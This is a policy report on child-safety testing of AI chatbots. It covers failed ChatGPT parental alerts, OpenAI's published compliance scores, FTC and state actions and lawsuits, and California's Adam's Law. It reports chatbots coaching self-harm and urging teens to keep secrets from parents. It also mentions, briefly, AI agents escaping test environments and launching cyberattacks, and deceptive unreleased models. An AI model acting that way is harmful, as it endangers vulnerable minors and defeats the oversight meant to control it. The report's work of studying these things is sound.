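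The parental alerts failed most clearly. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent's account received an alert. The sample is small, but if alerts worked even a quarter of the time, the chance of getting no alerts from twelve accounts would be about 3% (0.75^12). *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to tell parents in time.

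OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. This may be partly right. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and if the alerts depend on something similar, a new account would have too little history to trigger them reliably. The missing alerts would then all have the same cause, and the 3% calculation would not apply to older accounts. But every teenager starts with a new account, and some will be in crisis on the first day. Parents who read that OpenAI will notify them about dangerous chats have no reason to expect a waiting period.

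Common Sense Media campaigns for chatbot laws, so readers may suspect it of looking for failures. But it also worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure earlier in 2026, so hostility to the company probably doesn't explain its findings. A stronger criticism is that an overall rating depends on many judgments about how much each failure matters. The finding about missing alerts doesn't depend on those judgments, and OpenAI could settle the dispute over it by publishing how often alerts reach parents and how long they take.

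### What the companies publish about their own tests

aggregoctt's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards were less effective in long conversations. In October 2025, the company said an updated GPT-5 was more reliable in such conversations. It also announced, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, that its standard safety testing would start including emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide.

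In OpenAI's new tests, the GPT-5 model released that August complied with company policy in 27% of difficult mental-health conversations and 51% of those about emotional reliance, according to figures the company published with its October update. The updated model complied in 93% and 98%, respectively. On a separate test about suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%.

These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI builds such tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, which almost guarantees the older model a low score. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also reports a smaller change found by human experts, who compared 677 replies on mental health. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which is a different and older model than the one used as the baseline in the tests.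 Even so, a model that already had hundreds of millions of users improved a great deal within about two months, once the company measured the problem. That is evidence for testing models before release and against letting the company alone choose the tests.

OpenAI published its first scores for users under 18 in August 2026, in the system card *GPT-5.6* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety and abilities. The table compares a new default model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the one it replaced. Each figure is the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies.

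| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Under 18: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Under 18: gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Under 18: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Under 18: sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Under 18: self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Long simulated conversations: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
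| Long simulated conversations: mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Long simulated conversations: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

In the tests for minors, the new model still broke the rules on eating disorders in almost one case in five. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models on these tests. That is hard to reconcile with a 17-point gain on eating disorders unless the test was very small, because a gap that wide would normally be significant with more than about 50 conversations per model. The system card does not say how many conversations the test used.

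The last row of the table is more worrying. In long conversations with a simulated user who pushes towards self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this increase statistically significant but released the model anyway. It said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy.

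OpenAI's decision is defensible because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and the tests generally leave out the app's additional safeguards. In an earlier system card, OpenAI said its simulated tests are close to a worst case, whereas measurements of live use show how often problems occur. A small group of users in long, dangerous conversations could therefore fare worse without visibly changing the live average. That group includes the teenagers whose deaths prompted the calls for testing. OpenAI had not published a pass mark in advance, so outsiders can't tell how large a drop would have stopped the release.

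In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for minors, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. On the long simulated conversations, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors.

Some published results are too vague to be of much use. OpenAI said in 2026 that new safety summaries had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%, NeuronFeed reported. That could mean the share of safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

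Other companies have also added protections for teenagers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several:

- Meta lets parents set time limits, see summaries of chats and restrict which chatbots a teenager can use.
- Google strengthened the content rules for teenagers who use Gemini.
- Snap lets parents restrict access to its chatbot, My AI.
- xAI added a children's mode to Grok, with a PIN so that a child can't switch it off.

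Of the safety changes chatbot companies have made, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors went furthest. Most of the changes followed lawsuits or public criticism. A list of safety features, such as one that includes OpenAI's parental alerts, doesn't show how often the features work.

Voluntary testing has clearly made some chatbots safer, especially on sexual content and explicit talk of self-harm. But it did not stop a company from releasing a model before it had a test for emotional reliance, or from marketing an alert to parents that failed in more than a dozen accounts. It also doesn't require companies to publish their results. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the drop on self-harm, since its critics would not otherwise have known about it.

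### From a harmful reply to actual harm

None of these tests measures how often real minors receive harmful replies. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use a chatbot in a given week, ten of them mention self-harm, and the chatbot mishandles three of those ten conversations. Testers who send only messages about self-harm would find a failure rate of 30%, but only 0.3% of the teenagers would have experienced a failure. Companies are therefore right to object when critics present a test result as the experience of a typical user, but safety tests exist to protect people like those three teenagers.

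To estimate the real frequency, researchers would need to know how many minors have risky conversations and what the chatbot writes in them. Surveys provide some of the data on how many. *ai chatbots and teens' mental health* (Moen, 2026) cites a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* which found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental-health advice by late 2025. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody. Parents' complaints will therefore miss many conversations, and if an alert fails, there may be no adult who knows about the problem.

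OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal intent, and it gives a similar figure for emotional dependence. Both estimates cover users of all ages, so teenagers' rates could be higher or lower. The company calls both estimates rough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Chakarian (2026) noted in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. To estimate harm, such reports would have to include the share of risky conversations that the chatbot mishandled, checked by someone outside the company.

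Even a complete count of bad replies would not show how much harm they cause. Teenagers who are already in danger are more likely to discuss suicide with a chatbot, so a link between such conversations and later self-harm would appear even if the chatbot had no effect. A chatbot might also make one teenager feel worse and persuade another to call a crisis line. Tests with simulated teenagers can't measure these effects because there is no real teenager to follow up with.

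Researchers could study whether chatbots' replies lead to self-harm by tracking what happens when a company updates its model, since they couldn't ethically assign vulnerable teenagers to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. An update changes the replies for many users at about the same time, whatever their state of mind. If emergency visits for self-harm among heavy users fell after a large improvement, such as the one OpenAI reported in October 2025, that would be fairly strong evidence that the earlier replies had done harm. Companies would have to share usage data, and hospitals would have to link it to medical records with strict privacy protections. The study would also need a very large number of users, because such emergencies are uncommon in any given week, even among teenagers in distress.

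## What have regulators demanded under existing law?

Government agencies can obtain company records that outside researchers can't, and since 2025 federal and state officials have demanded a lot of information about chatbots and children, but they have not created a general duty to test. As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require a company to test a chatbot for harm to minors before releasing it. When Kansas sued OpenAI in October, Attorney General Kris Kobach complained that Congress had "deliberated about AI for more than a year" while people came to harm (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*).

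### What federal law covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has the broadest powers over chatbots. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Offering a chatbot that coaches 13-year-olds in extreme dieting could well meet that definition. But the FTC would have to prove it in a case against a particular company, and the Act doesn't require the company to look for the problem before release.

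Advertising law comes closer to a testing requirement. Under a policy from the 1980s, the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The agency applied this policy to a chatbot when it acted against DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026). The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the chatbot performed at that level. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers needs evidence that it is. But a company can easily avoid this obligation by making no safety claim, and a slogan such as "built with families in mind" is probably too vague to count as one.

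The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act governs the personal data that companies collect from children under 13, so a company can comply with it and still release a chatbot that gives those children bad advice.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some products before release, but it has authority over a chatbot only if the chatbot is a medical device. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, and the FDA judges intent largely from the maker's claims. Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. If the maker of Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot, advertised it as a treatment for teenage depression, the company would normally have to give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before release. It wouldn't have to do so if it advertised Pip as a friend who is always awake,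 even if teenagers told Pip the same things in both cases.

FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices built on generative AI. The agency had not authorized any such devices at the time. Most teenagers who ask a chatbot for mental-health advice probably use general products that make no medical claims, so the FDA's rules cover little of the use that worries parents.

### The FTC's inquiry

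In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate chatbots that act as companions. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025).

The commission asked how the companies "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment". It also asked how they approve characters, make money from engagement, enforce their age limits and inform parents about risks. The answers would be useful to anyone designing a testing law, because they should show which harms each company looked for and whether it looked before or after children were using the product.

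The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require written reports from companies for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Companies must answer, and the FTC can go to court if one refuses. But the orders don't require a company to test its chatbot, change it or delay its release. A company that has never tested its chatbot can comply by saying so, though admitting that it never tested for self-harm could lead the FTC to open an investigation.

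Studies of this kind usually end in a report. In January 2025, for example, the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, about a year after ordering the companies to provide information. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the chatbot study, although more than a year has passed. Until it does, the public and state legislators can't compare the companies' testing.

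The FTC also does not appear to have brought or settled a case over chatbot harm to minors since the study began. Before the study, in January 2025, it referred a complaint about My AI, Snap's chatbot, to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented.

The FTC began a broader investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links it to growing concern about AI safety, including incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency requested documents on safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned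 to compel executives to testify.

These demands are a more serious threat to the companies than the 2025 orders, because the FTC uses them to gather evidence for possible lawsuits. They might expose gaps in child-safety testing, since they cover safeguards and marketing, but the incidents behind them mostly involve hacking and deceptive behaviour by unreleased models. Curi notes that Ferguson has endorsed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. That endorsement doesn't create a rule for how a company must establish that a system is safe.

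One FTC proposal might complicate protections for minors. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement under which developers would "likely" commit deception if they steered a chatbot's answers towards objectives that users don't expect. The agency's concern is accuracy, but a developer also steers a chatbot by instructing it not to give calorie targets to a 14-year-old. Techdirt, which opposes the proposal on free-speech grounds, notes that developers could avoid liability through clear disclosure. A company could therefore probably keep its protections for teenagers by describing them openly.

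### The attorneys general's letters

State attorneys general have asked for much more than the FTC has. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to major AI companies about child safety, as NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) records. The December letter from 42 attorneys general to thirteen companies went into far more detail. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) lists its main requests, which included:

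- "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" of generative AI models
- independent audits that state and federal regulators could review
- regular, formal assessments of the effects on child safety
- access for academics and civil society groups to evaluate systems before release
- named executives responsible for dealing with harmful outputs

The outside evaluators would be free to publish their findings "without prior approval from the company", according to the wording quoted by Storyboard18. This may be the most valuable request on the list. OpenAI chose which of its scores to publish, and it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a decline in its self-harm score for long conversations. If an outside group had found that decline first, OpenAI would have had to defend its decision before the release.

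The attorneys general asked for tests only for sycophantic and delusional outputs, so a company could run them without checking for sexual content or eating disorders, which only the child-safety assessments would cover. The letter also did not define "reasonable and appropriate" or set a minimum number of conversations or a pass mark. One company's lawyers might decide that twenty short chats are enough, while another company might simulate months of use. California Insider reports that the attorneys general also asked companies to separate safety decisions from "revenue optimization". That would probably do more than a vague testing standard to stop a company from releasing a model that tested badly.

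The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these measures by January 16, 2026. Neither the letter nor its deadline had legal force, and the letter closed with "We respectfully urge you", as quoted by Inside Investigator. But the attorneys general also warned that some outputs might already be illegal, because encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states. That warning would make it harder for a company to convince a court that it didn't know about the danger.

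Microsoft declined to comment when the letter became public. None of the thirteen companies appears to have publicly accepted the whole list. Some have since adopted parts of it, as OpenAI did when it published test scores for users under 18, but nobody outside the companies can say how much the letter influenced those decisions.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI than those of other states because they could use their powers over nonprofits to block its planned corporate restructuring. In September 2025 they told the company they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). The following month they let the restructuring proceed after OpenAI accepted several conditions, including one that lets a safety committee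 of its nonprofit parent halt the release of a model. The committee can therefore act on a bad test result, although the condition doesn't specify which tests it must see.

### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends.

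The suits rest mainly on consumer-protection laws. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which regulates how companies design online products for children. The central question in most of the cases will probably be whether OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa also accuses the company of failing to give proper warnings or restrict use by minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

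Bernard and Hendrix reported that the allegations include insufficient safety testing, but the attorneys general have focused on deception in their public statements. Under a typical consumer-protection law, failing to test a product is evidence that the company had no basis for calling it safe, but isn't a violation in itself.

Some of the states' rhetoric is overstated, such as the claim by West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, that ChatGPT has "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide. Outside tests have found guardrails that work some of the time, particularly when a user mentions suicide explicitly. A claim about the parental alerts that failed in Common Sense Media's tests would be easier to prove, because a court could compare OpenAI's promise with the test results without deciding how a chatbot should reply to a suicidal teenager.

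OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and continues to improve them, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't rule out a serious problem. If 99 teenagers used the chatbot for ten minutes a day and one used it for five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

The states want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The second demand has little to do with minors, but OpenAI would have to meet it before building a product. The states could ask for a similar condition on releasing chatbots to teenagers.

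Florida had sued first, in June 2026, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing a statement on OpenAI's parental-controls page. Besides consumer protection violations, the state alleges negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). A negligence claim makes testing more important because a court can ask whether a careful company would have tested for the danger. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, so the total will depend heavily on whether a court counts each misleading statement, each user or each conversation as a violation.

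Other companies have faced similar suits. Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over several features, including My AI. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had endangered children and misled the public about safety. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over inadequate safeguards, but that case is about AI development more generally.

The states' model is their litigation against Meta over social media. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after the state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing otherwise. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief. That month Meta also settled with nearly all the other states, agreeing to change Facebook and Instagram and to pay up to about $18 billion. These cases concern feeds and product features more than chatbots, and OpenAI will probably argue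 that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech. Still, the cases show that a state can win a very large sum without a law written for the technology.

### Imposing tests on one company

A settlement could require a company to test its chatbots even though no law does. The parties would write the duty into their agreement, and a judge would issue it as an order. If the company later skipped the tests, the state could ask the court for penalties without proving its original case.

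The FTC has imposed similar requirements on individual companies in other fields. When Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a privacy case in 2019, it also agreed to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a stricter order in 2023 over facial recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order banned the technology in the chain's stores for five years and required assessment and testing before any later use.

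An order for Pip's maker could be much more specific than the letter from the attorneys general. It could require 6,000 conversations with simulated minors before each release and after any change to Pip's model or memory. An outside laboratory could keep some scenarios secret, and the state could receive the results before the new version is released. The order could also set a pass mark, which would give one company something close to certification.

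A state would find it harder to get such terms from a judge after a trial, because an injunction normally has to address the violations the state has proved. If Florida proved only that OpenAI had exaggerated its parental controls, a judge might order the company to correct the claims or fix the controls, but it would be difficult to justify requiring a test of how ChatGPT discusses eating disorders. A company can agree to broader terms in a settlement, and may do so to avoid a trial or a larger penalty.

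On September 28, 2026, Florida also asked the court for a temporary injunction, which could bind OpenAI before a trial. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the request as still under consideration. States seeking such an order generally have to show that they are likely to win, and judges may hesitate to impose an elaborate testing programme at that stage.

Any such order would not bind competitors. Meta's settlement includes an unusual attempt to get around this. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), about $5.3 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting some of the same changes and each paying a similar sum. This gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals, but it doesn't require those companies to change anything. OpenAI has also complained about being singled out, saying that it wants policies for "the entire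 AI industry — not just one company". That is a fair argument for a general rule, whatever the company's motives.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for a rule

Enforcement after the fact has advantages. The states can sue now, without first deciding how many failures in 6,000 conversations are acceptable. They can use the courts to obtain internal test results and emails that the company would not publish. A lawsuit can also address failures that a test of the chatbot's replies would miss, such as an alert that never reaches a parent. Legal pressure also changes products, as when companies added protections for teenagers after families sued.

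Litigation is slow, however. The states that sued Meta in 2023 settled in August 2026, almost three years later. OpenAI published system cards for two major new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, within about a month of each other in 2026. If a case over one model took as long as the Meta case, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the court ruled, and a 13-year-old who had used it would be 16.

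The threat of a lawsuit could still persuade a company to test in advance, but this works much better for rich companies. Suppose thorough testing costs $1 million and skipping it adds two percentage points to the chance of a $942 million judgment, the total in New Mexico. The expected cost of skipping the tests is then about $19 million (0.02 × $942 million), so a company the size of Meta should pay for them. A start-up with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $200,000 and it would save money by not testing.

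Many small companies make companion chatbots, and even a well-known company can run out of money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. A state can generally continue a consumer-protection case against a bankrupt company, but it usually has to wait with the other creditors to collect any penalty.

Deception cases can also discourage testing. If a company finds a problem with its chatbot and still advertises it as safe, the test results will be damaging evidence that a company that never tested wouldn't have to hand over. Plaintiffs could quote the decline in performance on self-harm that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they have less to use against a competitor that published nothing. The FTC's demand for a reasonable basis and negligence claims like Florida's encourage testing, since both can penalize a company for not checking. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, and a cautious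 lawyer might well advise a company to test less, or at least to write less down.

A rule requiring every company to test its chatbots and keep the results would remove the advantage of not knowing their risks. It would also make later lawsuits easier to decide, because a court could see what the company knew when it released the chatbot.

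## What does California's Adam's Law require before release?

Adam's Law comes closer than any other US statute to requiring companies to check chatbots for harm to minors before releasing them. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe it as the only US law that makes operators of companion chatbots both assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

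From July 1, 2027, a company that lets minors use its companion chatbot must write a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified version. It must also take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies. The largest companies will also need independent audits, starting by January 1, 2029. But the enacted text of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, doesn't specify a test that a chatbot must take or a score it must reach.

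### What California already required

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A company could meet this condition of release by writing a protocol and publishing the details, without checking whether the chatbot followed it.

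For users they knew to be minors, SB 243 also required operators to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions (GovBuddy, *SB 243*, 2025, a bill tracker's copy of the law).

Adam's Law replaces these three duties with a much longer list. The rest of SB 243 stays in force, including the suicide protocol and the right of injured users to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

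The deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until July 1. For those six months, California will apparently have no rule that a companion chatbot must remind a 13-year-old to take a break. This is probably a drafting oversight, and companies have little reason to remove the reminders in the meantime.

### Which companies and chatbots count

An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. If the maker of Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for ages 13 and over, built it on a model licensed from OpenAI, Pip's maker would have to assess Pip. OpenAI probably would not, even though it knows far more about how it trained the model. OpenAI is itself the operator of ChatGPT. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to their staff.

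The law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots that were not designed for companionship. The law exempts some video-game characters, some voice-controlled speakers, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A chatbot that helps with homework and also discusses a breakup does not fit the technical-help exception, because it is not used only for that purpose.

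An operator that bars minors must determine its users' ages and publish how it does so, but it does not have to conduct a risk assessment or undergo an audit. A company can therefore avoid most of the law by closing its chatbot to minors, as Character.AI did with open-ended chats. This protects minors if the age checks work, but any who get past them will be using a chatbot that nobody had to assess for risks to minors.

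### Establishing who is a minor

Operators can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for minors. The law sets no later start date for this rule, so it appears to apply from January 1, 2027.

Apps will usually get the user's age from the phone. A 2025 law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at account setup and to pass apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* notes that the law doesn't require parental permission for downloads.

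When a chatbot can't get this signal, for example because the user opened it in a web browser, the operator must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed regulations under that law in May 2026 and expected to finish them by the end of the year. Eichen and Leong report that the draft allows facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but treats self-declaration as insufficient.

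A website can't rely on a user's own statement of age, but an app can rely on an age signal that may be based on whatever age someone entered when setting up the phone. A 12-year-old using a parent's old phone could therefore be treated as an adult in the app but as a child on the website.

The law's wording may let an operator skip the risk assessment by treating every user as a minor. Most of the law applies only to an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined", and an operator that protects everyone equally never determines anyone's age. The provision that allows operators to treat everyone as a minor also requires only the day-to-day protections and the limits on advertising and data use, and doesn't mention the risk assessment or the audit. A court might well reject this reading because the operator plainly admits children, but a company's lawyers could argue for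 it. Few large companies are likely to choose this option anyway, since it would put their adult users under the time limits meant for minors.

### The risk assessment

The assessment has to address four "covered harms" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
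- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The second category of harm will probably cause the most argument. A "reasonable child" presumably reacts as a typical child would, but the children most likely to come to harm are already depressed or isolated. An operator could conclude that a typical 14-year-old would be little affected by a reply that devastated a vulnerable one. This matters less for suicide and self-injury because they are physical harms, which the first category covers without the "reasonable child" limit. It matters more for emotional dependence, which an operator could leave out of the assessment by judging it less than severe.

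The document must summarize the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm" and describe the methods at a high level. The operator must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any tests of its own and any child-safety organizations, experts or researchers that helped it develop new methods. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify doing nothing more. This requirement is sensible because a company could easily tune its chatbot to a public benchmark.

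The word "any" creates the largest uncertainty in the law. It could mean that an operator must evaluate each harm and summarize the results, or only that it must summarize whatever evaluations it has done, which could be none. The first reading fits better with the demand for a "comprehensive" assessment and a description of methods. But the requirement to justify a lack of further evaluation applies only to operators that relied on public benchmarks. Read literally, that requirement covers a company that ran only a public benchmark such as KORA, but not one that ran no evaluations at all. The law also leaves "evaluation" undefined, so an operator might count a staff discussion as one.

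Before release, the operator must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has identified. If Pip's maker found 11 promises of secrecy in 200 test conversations about self-harm, it would report them in the assessment and would have to respond, perhaps by changing Pip's instructions. It would not have to repeat the test. If it repeated the test and found six promises, it could still release Pip as long as the measures were reasonable.

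This duty covers only the risks named in the assessment, so a company has an incentive to do a superficial assessment that leaves it with less work. Auditors and prosecutors could challenge a plainly inadequate assessment, but only if they saw it.

The company publishes a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents and responds to harm, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots, which is reasonable for a company with thousands of characters running on one model. However, two characters on the same model can behave very differently if one is a maths tutor and the other is a jealous boyfriend.

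### What counts as a substantial modification

A new assessment is required whenever an update "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. Replacing the underlying model would almost certainly qualify. Smaller changes are harder to classify. In the SAFE-Teen tests, changing only the system prompt greatly reduced failures on emotional dependence, and an equally short edit could make a chatbot worse. The operator first decides whether a change is material, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about changes it considers minor.

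The rule could also delay improvements. If a company discovers that its chatbot is encouraging children to starve themselves, the fix may count as a substantial modification that requires an assessment first, and the rule has no exception for emergencies. The company could restrict minors' access while it completed the assessment, or write a short assessment quickly. Regulators are unlikely to punish a company for fixing a dangerous fault before finishing the assessment, but an explicit exception would have been better.

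### What must be in place on the first day

The law also regulates the product itself, which gives a risk assessment specific requirements to check. From July 2027, an operator that admits minors must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively, and discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern. Pip's promises of secrecy might well fall under that last example. Many of the requirements resemble the rules that graders apply in published benchmarks.

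By default, the chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit a minor to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. These defaults may protect children more than the assessment does, because they restrict the long, connected conversations in which chatbots seem most likely to fail.

Operators may turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have controls that provide "effective guardrails" against a decline in safety. A company could hardly know whether these controls work without running long test conversations with memory on, so the law comes close to requiring multi-turn tests for this feature, though it doesn't mention them.

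The operator also needs a crisis protocol. Under the enacted text, when an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This gives operators more choice than Lecher (2026) described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, which reported that they must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator must also notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

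The law expressly requires operators to test only whether people can find and use the safety features, such as time limits. Operators must run this test with representative groups of children and parents by January 1, 2028, and every two years after that. The law does not expressly require them to test how the chatbot replies when a child mentions suicide.

### The independent audit

An operator must have its first child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes a companion chatbot publicly available, whichever is later. Further audits follow every two years. The operator must also have an audit before releasing a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Because the operator writes that assessment, it largely controls whether this extra audit happens.

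Until 2032, the audit rules don't apply to an operator whose gross revenue in the previous year was below $500 million. The exemption spares start-ups a large expense, but it also covers many of the companies that specialize in AI companions. Two of the three deaths that prompted much of this debate involved Character.AI, whose revenue was probably far below the threshold. Small operators still have to write risk assessments, but they apparently don't have to keep the supporting documents, because that duty is part of the audit rules.

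The auditor examines whether the operator has established and followed policies that comply with the law. The auditor's report must describe the operator's internal controls, the measures it took against the risks to children, and the testing it did to see whether those measures worked. The testing requirement gives companies a reason to test, since the auditor would otherwise have little to describe. But auditors don't have to run test conversations with the chatbot themselves. The law entitles them to the necessary documentation and doesn't mention access to an unreleased chatbot. Operators may restrict auditors' note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, privacy or security.

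Suppose Pip's maker has a written policy of testing each version with 50 conversations, follows it, and records that Pip failed in ten of them. An auditor could find that the company followed its policy. Whether the auditor should also object to the 20% failure rate depends on whether the company's measures were "reasonable", and the law doesn't specify an acceptable rate.

### Who may carry out the audits

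The rules on auditors are mostly in a separate law, AB 1405, which Newsom signed the day before Adam's Law. It creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars anyone who isn't registered from conducting the audits that state law requires. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains fairly strict rules on independence:

- The auditor can't have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
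- It can't audit a system or process that it helped to design or operate.
- Its staff can't negotiate for a job with the company while working on the audit.
- It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Licensed accountants can satisfy these requirements by following their own professional standards. Every registered auditor must report what it could not assess and any material gaps in the access it received, which should discourage companies from withholding evidence. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors known for leniency may attract more business.

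The timing of the two laws leaves a gap in the independence rules, which bind only registered auditors. Companies with a chatbot already on the market must complete their first audit by January 1, 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. They will therefore do most of that work in 2028, when an unregistered auditor can still conduct it.

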